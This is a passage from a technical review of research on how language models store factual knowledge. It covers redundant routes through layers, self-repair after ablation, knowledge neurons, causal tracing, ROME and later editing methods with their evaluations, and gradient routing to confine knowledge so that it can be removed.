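Hochman and colleagues show that one layer is rarely enough, and conclude that the model stores each fact across several layers. But a layer can be necessary without containing any of the fact. It might combine "Angela" with "Merkel", or convert the hidden state into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues themselves list such conversions among the possible functions of a layer on the route.

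The finished hidden state isn't always enough either. When they supplied it to all the later layers but used Gates's values in the earlier ones, Llama got 44.5% of the facts wrong and Qwen got 56.1% wrong. In those cases, other words must also need information from the name before the model has finished processing it.

### How much redundancy do the routes show?

An alternative route counts as different even if it shares some layers with the main one, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that most facts have two entirely separate routes. But Hochman and colleagues point out that their search is greedy. It always takes the longest jump, so it can miss routes that begin with a shorter one, and there may be many more than it found.

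They also caution that the model may never use the deeper routes when it runs normally. These routes could be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces the name through them.

The layer where an alternative route ends also depends on what the skipped layers are given. When Hochman and colleagues gave them Gates's values, Llama's alternative routes ended at layer 13.93 on average. When they used a copy of Merkel's most recent hidden state, the average was layer 17.73. The average length of the routes changed much less, from 9.47 steps to 8.99. The number of steps is therefore better evidence about the model than the layers in which they occur.

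Some routes may not retrieve a stored fact. A model could guess from her surname alone that Merkel speaks German, so a second route to "German" might carry only the information that the surname is German. Facts that nobody could guess from a name would provide a stricter test.

### Self-repair after a part fails

Researchers test whether other parts of a model take over on their own by removing one part and measuring how later parts respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They replaced one attention layer's output with the same layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the answer's score.

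The compensation of about 70% mentioned earlier occurred in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks also compensated, because they normally lower the score of the leading answer and lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed.

An earlier explanation for such backups was dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a model learns to work without them. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

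Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when a single attention head is removed, the rest of the model can make up for part of the loss. They found this self-repair in several model families, on ordinary text as well as facts. To measure it, they compare how much a head directly adds to the right token's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

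The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing a head improved the prediction. Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a useful head tends to shorten the final hidden state, and normalisation then scales up what remains. For example, suppose the right token has a score of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and scaling that up by 2% gives 14.79. The score falls by only 0.21, although no other head has taken over. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

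Self-repair can distort the ranking of parts by importance. If a head adds 1.0 to the score but later layers restore 70% of its contribution, it appears to add only 0.3. An unrepaired head that adds 0.4 would then rank above it. Rushing and Nanda expect searches for the most important parts to remain useful, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. The ranking is less reliable for parts near the cut-off, and it can fail badly where repair is complete.

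### Backups and counterweights

A model can restore 70% of a score without storing a second copy of the fact. Rushing and Nanda describe a part that adds *x* to a token's score and a later neuron that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, so together they add 0.3*x*. Removing the first part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*, even though the later neuron contains no copy of the fact. They found that such neurons account for much of the repair, with different neurons involved on different prompts.

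Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether substitutes switch on when a part fails or were pushing in the opposite direction all along. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the lead of the right verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength *λ* from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict:

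contribution = *b* + *γλ*

Suppose a unit has *b* = 0.5 and *γ* = −2. It normally contributes −1.5, so it opposes the right verdict. With the signal gone, it contributes 0.5, and an experimenter who looked only at this change would call it a backup. A unit that switched on when the main neurons failed would instead change little at first and then jump.

Most of the units followed straight lines. Of the 81, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 had no clear slope. Lines the researchers fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions fairly well at two strengths in between. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the main signal.

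The 52-to-16 split may not be typical, because the researchers chose units whose output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. A counterweight can also act as a backup. If *b* is positive, as in the example, the unit still supports the right verdict after the main signal has gone, so it must get some useful information from elsewhere. But we can't infer from the size of a repair how much of the missing information the model had in reserve.

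### Different neurons for different phrasings

A fact may also reach the answer through different neurons when someone words the question differently. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption that a fact keeps its knowledge neurons across phrasings. For each phrasing, they identified the neurons that most affected the right answer and then calculated a consistency score:

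consistency = neurons found for more than one phrasing / neurons found for any phrasing

If three phrasings lead to neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, two of the seven distinct neurons appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The researchers classed facts scoring below a fixed cut-off as inconsistent. Under all three of the search methods they tried, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B were inconsistent. These percentages depend on the cut-off, which was low. Even the facts that passed in Llama-3-8B had average scores between 0.16 and 0.19, so fewer than a fifth of their neurons recurred on average.

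The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are versions of integrated gradients and could share the same errors. Dai and colleagues had earlier used integrated gradients on BERT, but they kept only neurons that recurred in most phrasings of a fact, and so discarded the neurons specific to particular phrasings that Chen and colleagues counted.

Chen and colleagues got more direct evidence by erasing facts from Llama-3-8B. They set the neurons for one phrasing of a fact to zero and scored the erasure from 0 to 1. Inconsistent facts scored 0.34 on that phrasing but only 0.04 on others, while consistent facts scored 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing raised the inconsistent facts' score on other phrasings to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity.

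Chen and colleagues propose replacing the old assumption with "query localisation". On this account, neurons are tied to a particular way of asking a question, and attention determines which of them activate. When they suppressed attention to the tokens that receive the most of it, the neurons for the current question became much less active, while other neurons barely changed. However, those tokens usually include the attention sink, so disturbing the sink could explain some of the effect on answers.

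Different phrasings of a fact do seem to share some neurons. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons that scored highly and steadily across phrasings, the inconsistent facts reached 0.30 on other phrasings in Llama-3-8B, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Many facts may therefore rely on a small set of neurons shared across phrasings and additional neurons that depend on the wording.

### Neurons that can replace one another

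A fact can have more than one route through the model even for a single phrasing. An earlier paper from the same group, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), introduced "degenerate knowledge neurons". Suppose that suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 barely affects the model's recall of a fact, but suppressing all five prevents it. The two sets are then degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each set may also help with other facts, so the two aren't simple duplicates, and deleting one could still do harm.

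In a follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) grouped such neurons in GPT-2 by how strongly they connect to one another. Suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the right answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. For facts with exactly two groups, the figures were 7.9% and 53%. If each group independently removed 7.9% of the probability, losing both would remove only about 15%.

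The pattern in the Dublin example can also arise without two complete copies of a fact. Suppose each group adds 3 to the right answer's logit lead over its only rival. With both groups, the lead is 6 and the right answer has a probability of 99.8%. With one group, the lead is 3 and the probability is 95.3%, and with neither, the two answers are tied at 50%. Losing one group lowers the probability by about 5 percentage points and losing both lowers it by about 50, although each group supplies half of the evidence. Groups that each supply half produce this pattern only when the model starts out nearly certain. Measuring the change in the answer's logit as well as its probability would distinguish them from two complete copies.

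The researchers also selected groups that could express the fact by themselves, so their figures show that such groups exist but not how common they are.

### Neurons for a type of fact

Other neurons seem to serve a whole type of fact, such as who runs which company. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They count any single output of the three matrices in a feed-forward block as a neuron, which gives 835,584 in the smaller model. For each of 12 relations, they set to zero the 3,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished questions about that relation from others. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on companies or people not used in the selection. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

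The effect of zeroing neurons was cumulative. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing 50 neurons lowered accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, while the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right after 50,000 were zeroed. To see whether the later neurons in the ranking held particular facts, Liu and colleagues took questions that the model could answer without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000, and zeroed only the 2,000 neurons ranked below the top 1,000. Across all 12 relations, the model failed on 25 of the 103 questions. It could still answer the other 78, which it got wrong only when both sets of neurons were zeroed together.

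Relations also shared neurons. The sets for people's occupations and their positions in sport had 297 neurons in common, whereas two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11. Neurons for one relation can interfere with another. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent, but doing the same in the 13B model made them worse.

Facts that LLaMA2 could still state after losing 3,000 neurons tended to appear more often in Dolma, a large public text collection that Liu and colleagues used as a stand-in for the model's training data. The difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model. If the difference is real, repetition during training may give a fact more support than the model needs to state it.

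### Could one neuron still identify the entity?

Yona and colleagues found that a single neuron, an entity cell, could control access to what Qwen2.5-7B knows about a person. This can be true even if a fact has several routes through the model, as Hochman and colleagues found, because the two findings concern different units and different stages. An entity cell may help to establish whom the text is about, while each step in Hochman and colleagues' routes is an entire layer, with attention heads and thousands of neurons.

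Hochman and colleagues also checked whether the name's hidden state could identify the person. They inserted it into an unrelated prompt and looked for a layer from which the model could write out the full name. This worked on only 12.9% of the main routes in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The model can evidently find an attribute even when this test can't recover the name from any state along the route. An entity cell could still be active on those routes, because a signal that later layers use to find facts may not be enough for the model to write out the name.

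Nobody has yet shown both effects clearly in the same model. Hochman and colleagues traced routes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, where the evidence for entity cells is weak.

A joint experiment should therefore use Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers would choose entities with strong cells, trace the main and alternative routes for several facts about each, and zero the cell on every route. As controls, they would zero an equally active neuron in the same layer and ask the model about other entities.

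| Effect of zeroing the cell | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All routes fail for facts about that entity only | One neuron gives access to several routes |
| The main routes fail and the alternatives work | The model has another way to identify the entity |
| All routes still work | The model doesn't need the cell |

Researchers might be able to tell that some routes don't depend on the cell without zeroing it. If a route works while skipping the cell's layer, it can't depend on the cell, because the cell already has the value for a different person. To test whether the cell is sufficient, researchers could inject it as Yona and colleagues did, but let only the layers on one route process it. If the model still named the right spouse and birthplace, a single neuron would be enough to start retrieving those facts, and the layers on that route would be enough to finish.

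## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle by altering one matrix in one layer. This single change is enough even though Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have more than one working route through a model. The success of such edits at first seemed to confirm that the matrix had stored the fact, but later experiments showed that edits also work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

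### Finding the layer that matters

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the steps are:

1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the token vectors of "Space Needle" and run the model again. It can no longer tell which landmark the prompt names, so it usually gets the answer wrong.
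3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the hidden state of one token at one layer with its saved value. Let the rest of the model continue from there.

The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer. A state's effect is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. If noise lowers the probability from 92% to almost zero and restoring one state brings it back to 46%, that state recovers half of the lost probability.

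In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. (For these two figures, the researchers restored several neighbouring layers together, because a single block adds too little.)

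Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add facts about it to the hidden state. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes only the output matrix *W* of one feed-forward block. They treat the matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. Each key is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject evokes, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key. Even on this account, a fact is local to a layer but distributed over its neurons.

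ROME first averages the neuron activations on the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 random openings, which gives the key *k*. It then searches for a block output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, it changes the matrix so that *k* produces *v*:

*W*(new) = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

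The difference *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over ordinary text, so it shows which neurons tend to be active and which are active together. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ makes the change smaller along activation patterns that are common in other text. Suppose the key is (1, 1), and neuron 2's average squared activation in ordinary text is four times neuron 1's. If the two neurons are otherwise unrelated, 80% of the change goes to neuron 1's weights and 20% to neuron 2's.

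In a simpler example, a block has two neurons and two outputs, one that favours "Seattle" and one that favours "Paris". *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, so the output equals the key. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and the desired value is (0, 1). *Λ* is then (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edit changes the matrix as follows:

| | Before: neuron 1 | Before: neuron 2 | After: neuron 1 | After: neuron 2 |
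|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris" output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The next table shows what happens to three landmarks.

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Seattle | (0, 1), Paris |
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Paris | (0, 1), Paris |
| Pike Place Market | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), Seattle | (0, 1.4), Paris |

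The edit changes where the model places the Space Needle but not where it places the Eiffel Tower, because their keys are perpendicular. It also changes where the model places Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After all or nearly all of the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It also did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. On facts about similar subjects, which should not have changed, the model still preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the false facts equally well but reduced the score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

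They also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It generalised best on the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as confirmation that those blocks store the facts.

### Comparing the two fact by fact

Average tracing effects and average editing success can peak in the same layers even if the two are unrelated for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change.

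For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME at that layer to insert a false answer, and scored the edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability:

rewrite score = (*P* after − *P* before) / (1 − *P* before)

Tracing effects were a poor guide to which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

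One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore between the last layer and the others, which leaves little variation for tracing results to predict. However, they found the same lack of a relation when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, when they tested GPT-2 XL, when they used a second collection of facts, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

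They then looked for a version of the editing problem in which tracing would help. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain".

| Version | What the edit should achieve |
|---|---|
| Error injection | The model answers "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it gave when noise hid the name |
| Fact erasure | "Spain" becomes less likely |
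| Fact amplification | "Spain" becomes more likely |
| Fact forcing | The model answers "Spain" even when noise hides the name |

Across these versions and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, which left much more for tracing to explain than in the first experiment. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Its results were most clearly related to editing success in fact forcing, which has little practical use but closely resembles tracing. The erasure result counts most against the idea that tracing finds where a fact is stored, because deleting a fact should work best where the model stores it.

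Tracing results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for studying edits, reports that tracing placed a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt. One prompt was "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and another called the tower the most iconic structure in the city. ROME requires a single layer to edit, and this variation makes tracing a poor guide to which one to choose.

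Tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit than which layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared models that fill in blanks with similar models that write from left to right. In both kinds, tracing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward blocks on the subject's last token. In the blank-filling models, edits worked best on that token and much worse on tokens after the subject. But edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best range only partly matched the traced one, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits at them.

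### Control without storage

An edit can work in a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer, because every layer adds to the same hidden state. Suppose five layers each add 2 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes a sixth layer add 15 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", by 15 to 10, although the five layers still add the same amount to "Seattle".

The same is true of the imaginary machine that names capital cities. An engineer could replace "Paris" with "Lyon" by putting a device on the wire between the memory and the display. The device would work anywhere along the wire, so she could not learn from its success where the memory is.

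Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the layer held it before the edit. The several routes that Hochman and colleagues found would also make it easier for an edit to work at a layer other than the traced one.

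Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the point more strongly by editing randomly chosen locations in the model. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, using Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and had made answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each selected head.

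Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked far less well, often with no noticeable effect. This initially suggested that the original 16 heads were special. But the method computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes use, so it may produce poor edits for heads with low probe scores.

They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as one that could use all the heads. An edit trained at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. At five of them, none with a high probe score, editing the single head worked as well as editing all the heads.

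The single-head result is less extreme than it sounds. The edit wrote through only one head, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so it could use information from the other heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage over random heads when the model chose between given answers instead of writing its own. Neither point restores the original argument, because edits through random heads could also use information from the other heads and were equally good at changing what the model wrote.

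Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that editing studies need a control in which researchers try as hard to find a good edit at other places in the model as at the one they think is responsible for the behaviour. If the other edits also succeed, success at the chosen place is no evidence that the behaviour is located there.

### Does better location give cleaner edits?

Some researchers reply that tracing failed because a whole layer is too coarse a unit. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Localization of Memories* that ROME's edits often damage other facts about the same subject. After they used ROME to change the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, LLaMA-2-7B also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic.

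Their method, FiNE, edits individual neurons. It scores each neuron by how much it directly adds to the old answer:

score = *a* × (*e*·*w*)

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *w* is its output vector, and *e* is the vector the model uses to score the old answer's token. FiNE changes only the output vectors of the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact. In LLaMA-2-7B, this alters about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

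To test how much it matters where the edit is made, Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE on random neurons and ROME without tracing. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | New answer given | New answer given when the subject has another name | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| ROME without tracing | 96.8% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
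| FiNE on random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |

FiNE preserves far more of the subject's other facts than ROME, but most of this advantage remains when FiNE edits random neurons. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from changing few weights, and only slightly from changing the right ones. ROME also preserved more facts without tracing than with it.

Editing the selected neurons instead of random ones made the new fact carry over to other names for the subject 15.9 percentage points more often. In GPT-J, it also raised the edit's success rate from 85.6% to 99.8%. This is evidence that some places are better for editing than others.

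However, a good place to edit may not be where the model stores the fact. FiNE selects neurons because their output vectors promote the old answer, and most of them are in the later layers. For a fact about an Indian actress's citizenship, the top neurons promoted words such as "India", "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Like the neurons in *ACE*, these neurons may help produce the word after earlier layers have found the answer. Any name for the actress would lead to the same word, which would explain why the edits generalise so well.

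Neurons like these probably also help the model name India in answers about other people. The experiment could hardly detect damage to those answers, because fewer than 1% of the questions testing for side effects were about a different subject. FiNE's score of 92.6% shows that the edit preserves other facts about the actress, but gives almost no information about how it affects answers about other Indian citizens.

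A similar method gives another reason to doubt that the exact location matters. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, selected about 1% of a model's weights by their influence on the answers. Editing worked as well when they located the weights for only 200 facts, about a quarter of the collection, as when they located them for every fact. If weights chosen for one set of facts work equally well for others, the method hasn't found where each fact is, though the researchers infer that similar facts lie close together. They also made accurate edits in many layers, in both attention and feed-forward blocks. Editing more weights made the new facts more reliable but did more damage to other facts.

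### Edits that disturb one another

Pike Place Market moved to Paris in the worked example because its key overlapped with the Space Needle's. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how much damage such overlaps cause over a series of edits. If *kᵢ* is the key of edit *i*, the edit changes the output for another key *k*′ by

*p* × (*vᵢ* − *W*(*i*−1) *kᵢ*), where *p* = ((*C*⁻¹*kᵢ*)ᵀ*k*′) / ((*C*⁻¹*kᵢ*)ᵀ*kᵢ*)

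*W*(*i*−1) is the matrix just before the edit. The part in brackets is the change the edit makes for its own subject, and *p* is the share of that change that spills over, which is 0.8 for Pike Place Market. The total disturbance to a fact is the sum over all edits, so an editor can avoid it entirely only if every *p* is zero.

Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps in six model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. In every layer, most values of *p* were close to zero, but some were much larger. Larger models had smaller overlaps. The researchers attribute the overlaps to superposition.

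Small overlaps add up. Suppose each of 1,000 edits disturbs a fact by 2% of a full edit, in a random direction. The disturbances partly cancel, but they still typically total 0.02 × √1000, or about 63% of a full edit. This could be enough to change the answer, even though no single edit would have a noticeable effect.

These overlaps are evidence against each fact having its own part of the matrix. A fact can have its own key, but many other facts use the same neurons and weights. Locating facts more precisely could help an editor choose a layer with less overlap or make smaller changes, but it couldn't remove the overlaps.

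Interference may not be the only reason long series of edits fail. The derivation covers a single matrix and assumes its keys stay the same, but edits in earlier layers change the keys that later layers receive. Pan and colleagues found that ROME had almost stopped working in GPT-J after 100 edits, while FiNE still worked after 800, though less well than when editing a single fact. Changing fewer weights therefore seems to delay the failure.

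### How well editing works in practice

Most of the near-perfect scores in editing research come from an unusually easy test called teacher forcing. Evaluators feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and check whether it predicts the next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, they still give it "Wilhelm" before testing the next token. They also stop when the correct answer ends, so they never see what the model would write after it.

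In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models write freely and had another model judge the answers. They used ordinary questions that the models had got wrong before editing. Some edited models repeated the right answer over and over. Others gave it and then contradicted it, for example by adding that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat. FT-M fine-tunes the model without first locating the fact. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, MEND trains a second network to calculate the edits, and WISE and GRACE store new facts in added modules.

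| Method | One edit, teacher forcing | One edit, free writing | 1,000 edits in a row, free writing | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

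The paper's headline figure of 38.5% averages the second column of scores, and GRACE's near-total failure lowers that average. ROME and MEMIT still changed more than half of the answers when making a single edit. FT-M did slightly better than both in this model, about as well in Mistral-7B, and worse than ROME in Llama-3-8B (56.0% against 69.1%). Searching for the fact therefore has no consistent advantage over fine-tuning for single edits.

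After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M averaged 40.5% across the three models and the other methods about 3%. (The paper's text gives 9.3% for the others, but its table shows that this average includes FT-M.) However, FT-M also made the models lose most of their answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of those answers but taught the models almost nothing new. MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits together, but it still succeeded less than 30% of the time.

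Newer methods do better. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit aims to prevent interference by limiting each change to directions that aren't used by the knowledge it is meant to preserve. RLEdit learns to edit through reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit is designed for very long series of edits. The researchers also gave the model a list containing its original answer and the new one, and asked it to choose from memory.

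| Model | Teacher forcing | Free writing, exact answer | Chose the new answer from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

After editing with RLEdit, the model usually wrote the new answer when asked directly, but chose it from the list only slightly more often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. Niu and colleagues had seen a similar failure after editing a fact about Canada's capital. In both cases, the edit changed the model's response to one kind of question, but the model could still use the original fact to answer other kinds.

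AlphaEdit passed the list test much more often, so edits aren't always this shallow. But the edited model's scores on general benchmarks fell as the number of edits grew. Changing the same facts repeatedly also had lasting effects. The model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round of edits and 56.6% after a second round replaced those facts with false ones. When a third round restored the first set of facts, the score was still only 56.8%.

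Many researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and chose the layers with the largest effects. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after tuning. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the peak effect in GPT-J was in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and their descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for worked instances. It edited each group of layers separately. *CounterMoral* (2026) instead applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer, without tracing.

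Direct comparisons suggest that tracing improves edits only slightly. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3, which handles images as well as text. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for traced layers and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. On a harder test of whether the new fact carried over to detailed questions, the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3%, respectively.

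### Deciding where knowledge goes

Developers can avoid having to find knowledge by deciding where a model puts it during training. In one such method, gradient routing, they reserve some of the weights for a topic and control which texts can change which weights:

change in weight *i* = −*η* × *mᵢ* × *gᵢ*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *gᵢ* is the gradient for the weight, and *mᵢ* is a switch that depends on the text. Suppose a developer wants to be able to remove a model's knowledge of virology. She reserves 5% of the neurons in each layer. For texts about virology, she sets *m* to 1 for the reserved neurons' weights and 0 for all other weights, so only the reserved neurons learn from those texts. After training, she deletes those neurons.

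This supports a claim about location much more strongly than a successful edit does, because the training rule determined where the model could learn from those texts. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models that also developed compact circuits, but developers using that method don't choose where a circuit forms.

The rule can't guarantee that all the knowledge ends up in the reserved neurons. Some virology texts may be unlabelled, and the other weights will learn from them. The model may also be able to work out some of the deleted facts from general biology, which the developer wants to keep. After the deletion, she should therefore do more than test the model on virology questions. She could briefly retrain it on a few virology texts, and do the same with a model that had never seen any. If the first model learned much faster and did better on virology facts that weren't in those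 texts, some of the knowledge probably survived outside the reserved neurons.
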